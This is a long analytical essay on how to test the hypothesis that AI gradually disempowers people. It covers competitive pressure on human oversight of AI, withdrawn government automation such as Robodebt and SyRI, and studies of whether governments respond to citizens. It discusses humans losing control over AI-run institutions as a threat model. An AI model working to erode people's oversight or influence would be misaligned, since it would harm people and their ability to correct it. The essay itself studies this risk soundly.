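The fairest test would use industries where AI does the main work at least as well as experienced staff, at a lower price, and where most firms have handed that work over to it. Researchers would rank the industries by how easily customers can switch between suppliers, then follow them for five years. Two results together would count strongly against the claim:

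- Catch rates fall no faster in the most competitive third of industries than in the least competitive third.
- Within industries, the third of firms with the highest catch rates at the start lose no market share to the rest.

Suppose someone gives the competition claim a 50% chance of being true. If these results had a 15% chance of appearing when the claim is true and a 60% chance when it is false, they would lower that probability to 20%. The wider hypothesis of gradual disempowerment would lose less support, because Douglas has argued that people could lose influence without competitive pressure. Equal declines in human oversight across every industry would be a warning of this, since people would be losing control even where competition was weak.

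Firms with good oversight might keep their customers for other reasons, since very profitable firms can afford more reviewers. The EU's duties help researchers separate cause from effect because they apply to struggling firms as well as successful ones. A court ruling that suddenly made one industry liable for AI errors would help in the same way.

A proponent could reasonably reply, for now, that competition has not yet had time to reduce oversight. Most agents in the 86-system study ran only a few steps at a time, and a firm gains little by removing supervisors from systems that still need them. This reply gets weaker once AI can work without supervision. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review covered more pull requests than human review within months of the new target. If market pressure is as strong as the hypothesis requires, a decline in oversight should be visible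 a few years after capable AI arrives.

Market share moves more slowly, so a proponent should say how large a loss they expect. A firm that lost 5% of its remaining share each year because of strict oversight would lose about 40% of it in ten years, and researchers would almost certainly notice. At 1% a year it would lose less than 10%, which ordinary business fluctuations could easily hide. Ten years of data showing no clear loss would therefore not refute a proponent who expects only the smaller loss, but in that case the pressure on each firm is weak and governments have much longer to respond to it.

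## Government decision systems that were withdrawn

A government agency can drop an automated system without losing customers to a rival, so competition is less of an obstacle for it than for a private firm. If agencies still couldn't take decisions back from these systems, that would be good evidence for the delegation ratchet. The ratchet hypothesis predicts that the longer an agency has relied on a system, the less likely it is to remove that system, and the longer and more expensive removal will be.

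Governments have withdrawn dozens of automated systems, some after many years, so handing over a decision clearly does not become irreversible right away. It is much less certain whether removal gets harder with time, because nobody has counted the systems that stayed in place, and few of the withdrawn systems did work similar to what the hypothesis expects AI to do.

### How Australia ended Robodebt

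Robodebt was the popular name for the Australian government's scheme, run from July 2015 to November 2019, to recover welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how software took each person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period under review and compared the result with what the person had reported. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and truthfully report no income while on benefits. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so the person seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

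People had to explain the difference, and if they didn't provide enough information, the agency declared a debt and took the money from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Government lawyers raised doubts about averaging in late 2014, before the scheme began, according to Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the latest compensation. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. By the end of 2016, the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Beach thinks it was certainly clear by 2017 that averaging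 was unlawful, but the government kept using it for another two and a half years.

A lawsuit stopped the robodebt scheme. Deanna Amato, who had received one of the false debts, brought a test case in 2019 that led the government to admit the scheme was unlawful, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income.

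Repairing the damage has taken much longer. In 2020 the government cancelled the debts and agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action, on top of refunds. A new government then set up the Royal Commission, a key election commitment according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry made thousands of documents public, and victims used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. That led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which Beach approved in June 2026. The last payments are due in July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

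The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That total seems to include the cancelled debts, which nobody had owed:

1,763 + 112 + 548.5 = A$2,423.5 million.

Counting only money that the government has returned or agreed to pay gives

751 + 112 + 548.5 = A$1,411.5 million,

and more than half of that was money it had wrongly taken. Neither total measures what the ratchet is about, which is the cost of doing the work without the machine. The agency evidently could do it. About 202,000 members of the class action had debts that staff had worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar records instead of averages.

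So Robodebt lasted mainly because ministers and senior officials kept it going, not because the agency had forgotten how to manage without it. A welfare recipient and her lawyers then forced them to stop. This is evidence against the view that ordinary people can reverse a system only when those in power allow it, although the people who challenged Robodebt needed some luck. The law firm that ran the class action worked on a no-win, no-fee basis and agreed to cover the other side's costs if it lost. The court thought the case would probably not have gone ahead otherwise.

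The case also suggests that a system can become harder to withdraw the longer it runs, even if no one has lost the skills needed to replace it. The scheme produced an average of A$34 million in unlawful debts a month over its 52 months. Each month of delay therefore increased the eventual bill for admitting the mistake, which gave officials a stronger reason not to admit it. Any harmful system that a government runs for long enough could create the same incentive, whether or not it uses AI.

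### SyRI, MiDAS and England's exam grades

Courts and protesters have ended other systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) describes two more that were used to detect benefit fraud, SyRI in the Netherlands and MiDAS in Michigan. In England, the government withdrew an algorithm for grading school-leavers whose exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic.

| System | In use | What it did | What ended it | What followed |
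|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | 2014–2020 | Combined personal data to identify people who might be committing fraud | A ruling that it violated human rights | The government cancelled it |
| MiDAS | 2013–2015 | Identified supposed fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits | Legal challenges, after reviews and press coverage | The state stopped using it for automated fraud assessments |
| England's exam-grading algorithm | August 2020 | Adjusted the grades that teachers had proposed | Protests by pupils, parents and schools | Pupils received their teachers' grades where these were higher |

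MiDAS and Robodebt both wrongly accused thousands of people, who then had to prove their innocence. Redden and colleagues report that both systems continued for years after reviews, journalists and campaigners had made the damage clear.

England reversed its use of an exam-grading algorithm within days, under conditions close to ideal for a reversal. Pupils all received their results at the same time, so they could compare them and protest together, whereas Robodebt letters reached people one at a time, and a recipient could think the mistake was their own. The government also had a replacement ready because the teachers' grades were already on file. Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) mentions exam algorithms and the Post Office's Horizon computer system as high-profile British controversies. The quick reversal of a system that had run only once is weak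 evidence about systems that agencies have used for a decade.

SyRI is more relevant to gradual disempowerment, although it harmed fewer people in any obvious way. The Dutch ruling against it concerned people's rights, so the government could not have saved it just by showing that it caught a lot of fraud. AI may eventually make very few errors while doing things that people don't want. Courts would then need to be willing to stop systems that work well by the government's own measures, and this ruling suggests they sometimes are.

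### The Data Justice Lab's study of 61 systems

Redden and her co-authors at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, looked for automated public systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe. They did most of their research between February and September 2020. They found 61 cases by asking experts for examples and searching news reports and official documents. They then studied 12 in more detail and interviewed 23 people.

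Governments took decisions back from these systems in fewer than the 61 cases counted. Agencies had already put 31 of the systems into use. They stopped nine others after a trial and three during development. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums adopted in advance, mostly on facial recognition, though some of the police forces affected may already have tried it.

Most cancellations had more than one cause. Redden and colleagues recorded 147 contributing factors in total, or about 2.4 for each system.

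| Factor in the decision | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by an official body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
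| Other | 5 |
| A company withdrawing its product | 3 |

Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of government review or legal challenge. The count of legal actions also includes nine city council bans, usually passed after years of campaigning. These ordinary corrections favour the benign automation account.

About half of the cancellations happened partly because officials doubted that the system worked. This was the most common factor, but it may matter less as AI improves, because officials will have less reason to doubt a system that reliably does its job. Gradual disempowerment concerns AI systems that work so well that nobody wants to bring back the staff they replaced. The 13 cases in which governments worried about privacy, fairness or discrimination are a better guide to that future, though some of these also involved inaccurate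 systems.

### Whether older systems are harder to remove

Some agencies have withdrawn systems after years of use. Among the 12 detailed cases, Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a crime prediction program, after about 11 years and another program, LASER, after seven. Several British councils stopped using automated risk scores to check benefit claims between 2013 and 2020. Durham police dropped a tool for predicting reoffending after four years. We would not expect the Los Angeles examples if dependence became irreversible within a decade, although predicting where to send patrols is only a small part of police work.

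These ages can't show whether removal gets rarer with time. That requires the removal rate at each age:

removal rate = systems removed at that age ÷ systems still running at that age.

Redden and colleagues give examples of systems that were withdrawn, but nobody knows how many systems were running at each age. Without those numbers, the examples can't show whether a ratchet makes systems harder to remove the longer they run. If governments removed 30 of 600 systems in their second year of use and five of 100 in their tenth, the number of removals would fall, but the removal rate would be 5% in both years.

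A falling withdrawal rate wouldn't prove that agencies were becoming dependent on their systems, because the rate can also fall as bad systems are removed. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems that start together, half are bad, and agencies remove 20% of the remaining bad ones each year. The other half are good, and agencies remove 2% of the remaining good ones each year. In the first year, agencies remove 11% of all the systems. By the eleventh year, most of the bad ones are gone, so agencies remove only about 4% of the systems that are left, although none has become harder to remove.

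Researchers could avoid much of this problem by studying only systems that a court or auditor had found seriously at fault. They would measure the time from that finding to the system's removal and check whether older systems took longer to remove. Criticism alone would be a less consistent starting point. Robodebt's averaging ended nearly three years after the heavy criticism of 2016, while England's government reacted to criticism within days, and nobody could say how much of that difference was due to the systems' ages.

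### What the known cases leave out

A list of cancelled systems omits every failure that nobody noticed. Redden and colleagues found that the public often learned that a system existed only because a journalist had reported on it. Robodebt was easier to detect than many failures would be, because it sent people demands for money that they could check against their payslips. If a system wrongly puts someone at the back of a housing queue, they may get no letter and have nothing to check.

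The systems were also much simpler than the AI in the hypothesis. Robodebt relied on division and subtraction, and a victim's lawyer could explain the mistake to a judge in a minute. A modern AI system might weigh thousands of details about a claimant, and its errors might have no simple pattern. Redden and colleagues gathered their examples in 2020, so their list provides no evidence about how easily agencies can withdraw systems based on today's language models.

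These cases are an even weaker test because staff still had the skills to do the work themselves. Welfare officers could still read payslips in 2019, and teachers in England had never stopped grading pupils. If a tenth of an agency's staff leave every year and their replacements never learn to work without the system, about two-thirds of the staff who can will remain after four years, but only about an eighth after 20. An agency that could easily return to its old methods in 2030 might be unable to do so in 2045.

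Cancelling individual systems has not led governments to give up automation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services and a body to audit them. It did not call for an end to automation. It also recommended legal advice on the data exchanges still running between the tax office and Services Australia, the welfare agency. According to the agency, the government accepted 56 recommendations at least in principle. Redden and colleagues expect governments to keep developing new systems and say they don't want to discourage innovation.

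Both accounts predict this growth, so it would not be evidence for a ratchet unless people also became less able to reverse particular decisions. But a count of cancellations can hide a loss of control. If governments withdrew 60 systems while introducing 6,000, people would have less direct control than before, even if every withdrawal had gone smoothly. A count can also include reversals that never happened. Services Australia says that its debt scheme went through several versions under different names, and a researcher might mistake each renaming for a withdrawal.

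Because of these limits, the known reversals should change few people's minds about gradual disempowerment. Proponents don't claim that governments had lost the ability to drop a simple system by 2020. If reversals like these were 70% likely under the hypothesis and 80% likely under the benign account, they would lower the hypothesis's probability from 20% to about 18%.

### Whether people will notice and push back

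Jedlička objects that the disempowerment scenario lacks corrective feedback, by which he mainly means organised resistance. In his account, harm from AI would make people angry, and some of them would organise and win rules that reduced the harm. He argues that leaving this out treats people as onlookers while their own society declines.

He sees early signs of such a response in screenwriters' strikes over the use of AI, hunger strikes against AI companies and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise than it was for nineteenth-century machine-breakers. The bans that Redden and colleagues recorded are better evidence for his argument than these examples, because campaigners changed what police forces were allowed to do.

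Jedlička also expects resistance in the other direction. People whose jobs depend on AI companies could join the owners in defending the industry, and would have more money and political power than their opponents. He also describes lock-in, which is close to a delegation ratchet: sunk costs, established routines and the need to coordinate with others keep a technology in place even when a better one is available. His main historical example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. An act of parliament ended Britain's gauge dispute in 1846, and the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than 20 incompatible ones in the United States. Once a standard had spread, every railway had a reason to keep it, but people had managed to replace the earlier gauges even though those were entrenched too.

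His most original suggestion is that a forecast of disempowerment could help to prevent it. If enough people believe that AI is about to take over, their reaction could redirect its development before it is able to. He calls a large enough reaction a "social singularity".

Jedlička's alternative is also hard to test. He allows that events could follow the disempowerment scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. Ten years without serious opposition would therefore fit his view. He gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but he doesn't estimate how often people would succeed in correcting one.

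Some researchers who study the transition to advanced AI expect people to foresee gradual disempowerment, especially with AI systems to advise them, and to act to prevent it. Others reply that foresight is not enough when any company or country that holds back alone loses out. It would also be unwise to assume that someone else will solve a serious problem, because everyone could assume the same. Robodebt supports the more pessimistic view. Government lawyers foresaw the legal problem before the scheme began, but it still took five years and a lawsuit to stop it.

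Kulveit and colleagues also reply that AI would weaken the means people use to correct their institutions. For example, someone who wanted to use the state to protect workers would face companies that were growing richer from AI and spending some of that wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion. The table applies this argument to what helped people end Robodebt and obtain compensation.

| What helped against Robodebt | How AI could weaken it, according to Kulveit and colleagues | What researchers could measure |
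|---|---|---|
| People could check the sums themselves | Decisions become too complex to review without more AI | How often reviewers find planted errors without AI's help |
| Tribunals and courts ruled against averaging | Laws become so complex that people struggle to use the legal system | The cost and success rate of appeals |
| Journalists and campaigners publicised the harm | Companies use money from AI to influence public opinion | How many known failures outsiders discovered first |
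| Voters elected a government that had promised an inquiry | A state that lives on AI profits has less need to satisfy voters | Whether policy still follows what voters want |
| Staff could assess cases from payslips | Agencies and workers invest less in skills that AI is expected to replace | Whether staff can take over for a trial period |

This reply is plausible, but it is still a prediction. AI could also strengthen some of these means. A cheap AI adviser could have told each of Robodebt's 433,000 victims within minutes that averaging was unreliable, and helped them to appeal. In 2021 the court found little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, because the victims' lawyers did not yet have access to many important documents. AI could search such documents quickly once a court ordered their release, but it couldn't force a government to release them.

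A proponent who replies that successful reversals are a temporary feature of the early years should therefore say which of the measurements will get worse, and by how much. If all of them held steady or improved through years of heavy AI use, the proponent would have little reason to keep dismissing the reversals as temporary.

### Which reversals would count against the ratchet

The known cases are too old and too simple to refute the ratchet, but researchers could collect better ones. They would start with public registers of automated systems, which Redden and colleagues want every level of government to maintain and which cities such as Amsterdam and Helsinki already publish, and select agencies that let AI make most of the decisions in a main task. They would then follow every system that a court, auditor or parliament found seriously at fault, and compare systems in use for less than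 three years with those in use for at least seven.

These results would count strongly against the ratchet:

- Within two years of the finding, agencies withdraw or properly correct at least as large a share of the older systems as of the newer ones.
- When agencies withdraw an older system, they keep the service running at no more than 25% above its inflation-adjusted cost before automation. Compensation for past harm does not count towards this cost.
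- Few of the withdrawn systems return under another name within three years with the same fault.

The older systems should include some that worked well by the agency's own measures and that ministers wanted to keep. Otherwise the results would show only that governments can discard failed technology, which is already clear. "Properly correct" also needs a definition in advance, such as an independent audit that finds the fault gone. Adding a person to approve every decision would not be enough.

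The small number of cases would limit what researchers could learn. With 30 systems in each group, they would probably notice if agencies corrected 70% of the newer systems and only 35% of the older ones. Reliably detecting a difference between 70% and 60% would take about 350 systems in each group, and Redden and colleagues found only 61 across all ages. A study of this size could rule out a strong ratchet by 2036 but not a weak one.

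If results like these had a 20% chance of appearing with a ratchet and a 70% chance without one, someone who initially gave the ratchet a 50% probability would lower it to about 22%. The results would also make permanent disempowerment less likely.

Proponents could object that the most entrenched systems would never appear in this sample, because no court or auditor would dare to find fault with them or understand them well enough to try. This is a reasonable objection to any study that relies on scandals to find its cases. Governments could test it by choosing some agencies at random each year and having their staff work without AI for a month. The objection would fail if agencies that had depended on AI for ten years managed as well as those that had depended on it for two. If the agencies with ten years of dependence could not do the work, that would be the first strong evidence for the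 ratchet.

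## Studies of whether governments respond to citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for taxes, labour and military service, and would serve them less once AI supplied all three. Surveys in the United States suggest that policy follows public opinion as a whole, but they can't show whose opinions count most. Studies of oil-rich states, the closest existing parallel, reach conflicting conclusions about whether oil income harms democracy. Nobody has yet measured how a government treats its citizens before and after it stops needing them, but this would become possible if tax revenue shifted from wages to AI profits.

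### Comparing policy with opinion surveys

Political scientists usually measure responsiveness by asking people about a proposed policy and then checking whether it becomes law. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, gives the standard equation:

policy = α + β × preferences + e.

The coefficient β measures responsiveness, or how much a proposal's chance of success rises with public support. The constant α measures how much policy changes regardless of public opinion, and e covers everything else.

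People can get what they want without having any influence. Suppose 70% of voters want free school meals, and a government provides them because its AI advisers calculate that well-fed children learn more. If support then fell to 30% and the meals continued, voters' opinions would evidently have made no difference. Responsiveness, or how much policy changes when opinion changes, is therefore a better measure of human influence than satisfaction. But it is only a correlation between opinion and policy, since a popular president might persuade voters to support a policy that he was going to adopt anyway.

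The best-known data come from the political scientist Martin Gilens, who collected survey questions about 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. The proposals included building a fence along the whole Mexican border, cutting Medicare by $700 million and giving the president a line-item veto. Gilens estimated support for each proposal among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and recorded whether it took effect within four years.

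Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) used these data to estimate the influence of average citizens, affluent citizens and organised interest groups together. They found that affluent citizens and interest groups had substantial influence, but "average citizens have little or no independent influence". If that is true, AI can't take much influence away from average voters. The finding would also fit Kulveit and colleagues' suspicion that the state's need for workers and taxpayers does more than voting to keep governments serving people.

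### The dispute over average citizens

The affluent people in these data aren't very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Their opinions are also much like everyone else's. Support at the 90th percentile correlates at 0.94 with support at the median and at 0.84 with support at the 10th percentile. When two groups want the same things, it is hard to tell which one politicians are listening to.

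Gilens had earlier tried to solve this problem by looking only at proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the affluent and the poor, that left 723 proposals. His estimates imply that raising support among the affluent from 20% to 80% increased a proposal's chance of success from about 20% to 47%. The same rise among the poor increased it from 34% to 35%.

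Enns found that this way of choosing proposals can hide the influence of the poor. The table uses his estimates to separate proposals that the affluent liked more from those that the poor liked more.

| Support among the poor | Chance of success if the affluent liked it more | Chance of success if the affluent liked it less |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 14% |
| 80% | 56% | 28% |

In both columns, proposals with more support among the poor are much more likely to succeed. But proposals that the affluent liked more tend to have low support among the poor, and proposals that the affluent liked less tend to have high support. Anyone who combines the columns is in effect comparing the 34% with the 28%, and will conclude that the poor don't matter. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists within each group can vanish in the combined data.

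Enns tested Gilens's method on 1,000 simulated datasets in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence. The method typically estimated the influence of the poor at about zero and that of the affluent at three times its true value. Other researchers who used the method concluded that US policy ignores women, or even does the opposite of what they want. When Enns applied it to political parties, he found no response to Democrats or independents over more than two decades. These results are so implausible that the method is probably at fault.

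The corrected method can't show that the poor have influence, because it found roughly equal influence for the poor and the affluent even when Enns simulated a government that responded only to the affluent. The two groups' opinions are so similar that Gilens's data can't show which group has more influence. The data are more useful for comparing the public as a whole with interest groups, because the two often want different things. Enns found that policy followed public opinion at least as closely as it followed business groups, with coefficients of 3.1 for the public and 2.4 for business, a difference that could be due to chance.

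*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, counts how often the rich and the middle class get their way when they disagree. According to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, the two groups agreed about 90% of the time, and the rich won 53% of their disagreements. Across 1,779 proposals, that would be about 94 wins for the rich and 84 for the middle class, a difference that could be due to chance. But counting wins is a crude test of influence, because most proposals fail, so a group that opposes a change usually wins without doing anything.

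In 2015 Gilens and Enns debated how much these disagreements matter. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, claimed that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle class to get the policies they strongly favoured. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns answered that this finding came from 5.1% of the data, and that giving the middle class the same success rate would have changed only about 20 policies in more than two decades.

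That number is small, but people who get their way by coincidence could stop getting it once their interests diverge from those of the powerful. Relative disempowerment would also look like this. Rich people need clean water and safe roads like everyone else, but AI-run institutions might share fewer of the public's needs.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who questioned Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), doubts that the political conclusion changes much. Proposals still succeed more often when the affluent like them more than other people do. Enns isn't sure this gives the affluent an advantage. For example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported the Medicare cut, so it is among the proposals more likely to succeed, even though most affluent people opposed it. Enns agrees with Gelman that the data can't be used to measure the influence of billionaires,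 which may be much greater.

### What majorities can do now

To tell whether AI has weakened citizens' influence, researchers need to know how much influence citizens had before. That baseline is close to zero for average citizens if Gilens and Page are right. If Enns is right, it is well above zero for the public as a whole, but nobody knows how influence is divided between income groups. A future study should track what the whole public wants and record separately what business groups and political leaders want. Otherwise researchers could mistake a transfer of power to a few people for a loss of power to AI.

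The little evidence so far suggests that taxes and spending in rich democracies have followed the middle class's economic interests about as closely as before, even as market incomes became more unequal. If political influence depended tightly on economic position, we would expect the middle class's influence to have weakened. This is mild evidence against the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, although governments still needed nearly everyone's work throughout that period.

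Surveys also miss proposals that never reach the political agenda. A commenter on Gelman's post suggested that a policy gets onto the agenda only if some faction of the richest 1% supports it. This is speculation, but AI could narrow the agenda in a similar way while politicians kept responding to public opinion on the remaining issues. Asking randomly chosen citizens to propose some of the survey questions would help reveal such narrowing.

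Referendums are also useful evidence because the votes have real consequences. Another commenter pointed to Switzerland, where voters can overturn laws that parliament has passed. If poorer voters rejected a law that wealthier voters supported, parliament had probably followed the wishes of the wealthy more closely.

Today, even a large majority can't reliably get a specific decision made. Suppose most citizens of a liberal democracy want a company to turn off a particular data centre. The company has property rights, the courts will hear its objections, and few people vote based on one data centre. A determined majority could probably get a law passed, but it might take years. One unpopular decision in 2035 would therefore not be evidence of disempowerment. Critics can fairly say that power was already concentrated before AI, so a proponent has to show that majorities fail more often, or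 wait longer, than they used to.

### What oil states show

A government that sells oil can fund itself without taxing its people much. People who pay little tax have less reason to ask how the government spends its money, and they can't put pressure on it by refusing to pay. Rulers can also use the oil money to keep the army and powerful families loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have similar effects.

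Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending may weaken demands for democracy, oil money can pay for repression, and oil can make a country rich without the changes in education and work that often strengthen democratic movements.

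Comparing countries can't easily show that oil made any of them less democratic. Saudi Arabia, for instance, was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed countries over time, some of them back to the nineteenth century. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals.

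An example with invented scores shows how both findings could be correct. Suppose an oil state scores 2 out of 10 for democracy and its neighbour scores 7, so oil seems to lower the score by five points. If the oil state also scored 2 before anyone found oil there, its own history shows no decline. But oil would still have done harm if the neighbour rose from 2 to 7 over the same period and the oil state would have done the same without oil. Haber and Menaldo tried to allow for this by comparing oil producers with other countries in their regions.

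In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined the evidence and argued that the harm began only around the end of the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. Governments then took control of their oil industries and received the money themselves. In a later review of the research, Ross concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer, which is a narrower claim than that oil destroys democracies.

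If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI profits will depend on who receives them. *Position*, which proposes a token tax, points out that AI companies can avoid tax by moving their profits to low-tax countries. A country whose workers lost their jobs to a foreign AI company might lose wage taxes and gain little in return. Its government would be poorer but would still depend on whatever its citizens could pay.

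Evidence from oil-rich countries is a weak guide to what would happen in established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, but Norwegians kept working and paying high taxes, so their government still depended on them. Most of the oil research measures elections and civil liberties, which a country could keep even if policy stopped following public opinion.

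The small Gulf monarchies are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, yet citizens receive generous benefits and often well-paid government jobs. Like Saudi Arabia, these countries fit relative disempowerment, but their generosity counts against the idea that a state will neglect people as soon as it doesn't need their labour. The foreign workers have even less political influence than citizens, although the economy depends on them. Workers evidently gain little influence from being needed as a group if employers can easily replace each of them. A proponent could reply that AI would make everyone replaceable.

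### Schools and soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues also cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan to support the idea that states introduced mass schooling because they depended on their citizens. Her article *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) supports only part of this. She argues that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars because frightened elites wanted to teach the masses to obey. After the Chilean civil war of 1859, the central government expanded schooling in rebel provinces to teach respect for authority, not as a concession to the rebels.

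These governments did need their people not to revolt. But they used schools to control people, and teaching obedience is poor evidence that dependence makes a state serve its citizens. Schools may still have had effects that rulers did not intend. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations. That would support a link between schooling and political influence, though Paglayan's findings do not support one.

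The end of conscription provides a rough check on the claim about soldiers. Young men kept the vote after the United States stopped drafting them in 1973 and after Germany suspended its draft in 2011, which counts slightly against a close link between military service and political rights. But both armies still needed volunteers, and people can keep the vote while losing influence. Comparing policy with young men's opinions before and after the change would be a better test.

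### Retired people

Retired people do little paid work but keep a lot of political influence, partly because they vote in large numbers in most rich democracies. Britain's "triple lock" normally raises the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%. In the United States, the retirees' organisation AARP is one of the best-known mass-membership interest groups. People can therefore have influence without providing labour to the state, as long as they can vote and organise.

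The political influence of retired people is good evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which each group gets only what its current labour is worth. It is weak evidence about what would happen if a government needed nobody's labour, because retired people live in countries that still need workers. Those workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, so a government that abandoned pensioners would anger them too. Many pensioners also own homes, pay taxes on their income and have a claim to a pension because they worked for decades.

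Ageing countries could provide slightly better evidence. As the working share of the population shrinks, the state depends on the labour of fewer people. If policy there still followed the opinions of the whole public as closely as before, we should be less confident that influence comes from work. A proponent could answer that scarcity makes the remaining workers more valuable, whereas AI would make them less valuable.

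### A test based on government revenue

The most direct test would compare democracies whose governments come to live on AI profits with democracies whose governments don't. It could work as follows:

1. Each year, researchers ask a random sample of citizens in each of 20 democracies about 80 specific proposals. They also record what business groups and party leaders want.
2. They check whether each proposal becomes policy within four years.
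3. They track how much government revenue comes from taxes on wages and how much comes from taxes on AI profits.
4. They identify countries where the wage share falls by at least 20 percentage points and AI profits replace most of it, and compare responsiveness there before and after with responsiveness elsewhere.

Suppose that at first, raising public support from 20% to 80% increases a proposal's chance of success by 30 percentage points in both groups of countries. Ten years later, the increase is 15 points in countries that rely on AI profits and 26 points in the others:

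difference = (15 − 30) − (26 − 30) = −11 percentage points.

AI revenue can't explain the four-point fall in the other countries, which might reflect the decline in democracy that many countries were already experiencing before modern AI. Researchers would also have to check that responsiveness in the two groups had been moving in parallel before the revenue shift, and that it fell only after the shift. They should average over several elections, because policy can follow different people's opinions depending on which party is in power.

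Causation could still run the other way, since a government that already ignored its voters might choose to rely on AI profits for revenue so that it could keep ignoring them. The best cases to study would be countries that came to rely on AI profits for reasons the government did not choose, perhaps because a successful AI company already had its headquarters there.

How a government taxes AI also affects how much it depends on its citizens. *Position* describes a tax on final consumers' use of AI models, collected at the point of sale. A government that relied on this tax would still need citizens with money to spend, though it might have to provide that money itself. Researchers should therefore record taxes on AI use separately from taxes on AI profits.

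A large revenue shift could take a long time to arrive. *Position* reproduces a formula for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour:

maximum labour-tax revenue ÷ GDP = s ÷ (1 + ε × s),

where s is labour's share of income and ε measures how sensitive the taxable amount of labour is. If ε is 1, for illustration, a labour share of 60% allows a maximum of 37.5% of GDP. At a share of 40%, the maximum is still about 29%. Labour's share would have fallen by a third but the maximum by less than a quarter, so governments could keep relying on wages for years by taxing them more heavily.

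Researchers can already study governments that came to depend less on their residents' taxes for reasons other than AI. Ireland's taxes on company profits grew from roughly a tenth of its tax revenue in the early 2010s to more than a quarter a decade later, and a small number of foreign multinationals pay much of that money. In North Dakota, oil taxes became a major source of state revenue during the shale boom that began around 2008. Comparing these governments' responsiveness to citizens with that of similar governments would show whether such a shift changes established democracies. These would be partial tests, because both governments still needed their people's work.

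### The result that would count against the claim

The claim would be much less plausible if at least ten democracies made the shift from wages to AI profits and policy there still followed public opinion as closely as it did elsewhere. The estimate would have to be precise enough to rule out that responsiveness had halved. AI would also have to be doing most of the administrative work and much of the policing and defence in those countries, since otherwise the state would still need people as workers and soldiers.

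Judging by the uncertainty in Enns's estimate for the general public, researchers would need about 3,700 proposals in each group of countries before the shift, and as many after it, to reach that precision. With ten countries in each group and 80 questions a year in each country, that means surveying for about five years before the shift and five years after it. Researchers would then have to wait another four years to see what happened to the last proposals.

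If surveys began in 2027 and the revenue shift happened all at once in 2032, the results would be complete around the end of 2040. A shift that took five years would delay them until 2045. Gilens's data provide an earlier baseline for the United States, but the expanded version, with 2,334 questions, ends in 2006. By 2036 researchers could have results from places like Ireland and North Dakota and a good baseline for the main test, but they probably wouldn't have the main test's results yet.

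Suppose the main test found no extra loss of responsiveness, and that this result had a 25% chance under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis and a 75% chance under the benign account. The result would lower the probability of the hypothesis from 20% to about 8%.

Proponents could reply that institutions outlive the conditions that created them. Kulveit and colleagues say that a state that needs its citizens less would lose less by reducing their power, which doesn't mean it would do so within five years. This is reasonable, but a proponent who expects a delay should say how long it will be. If the delay is a generation, no test of this kind can refute the claim before the 2060s, and evidence that seems to support it in the 2030s should also count for less.

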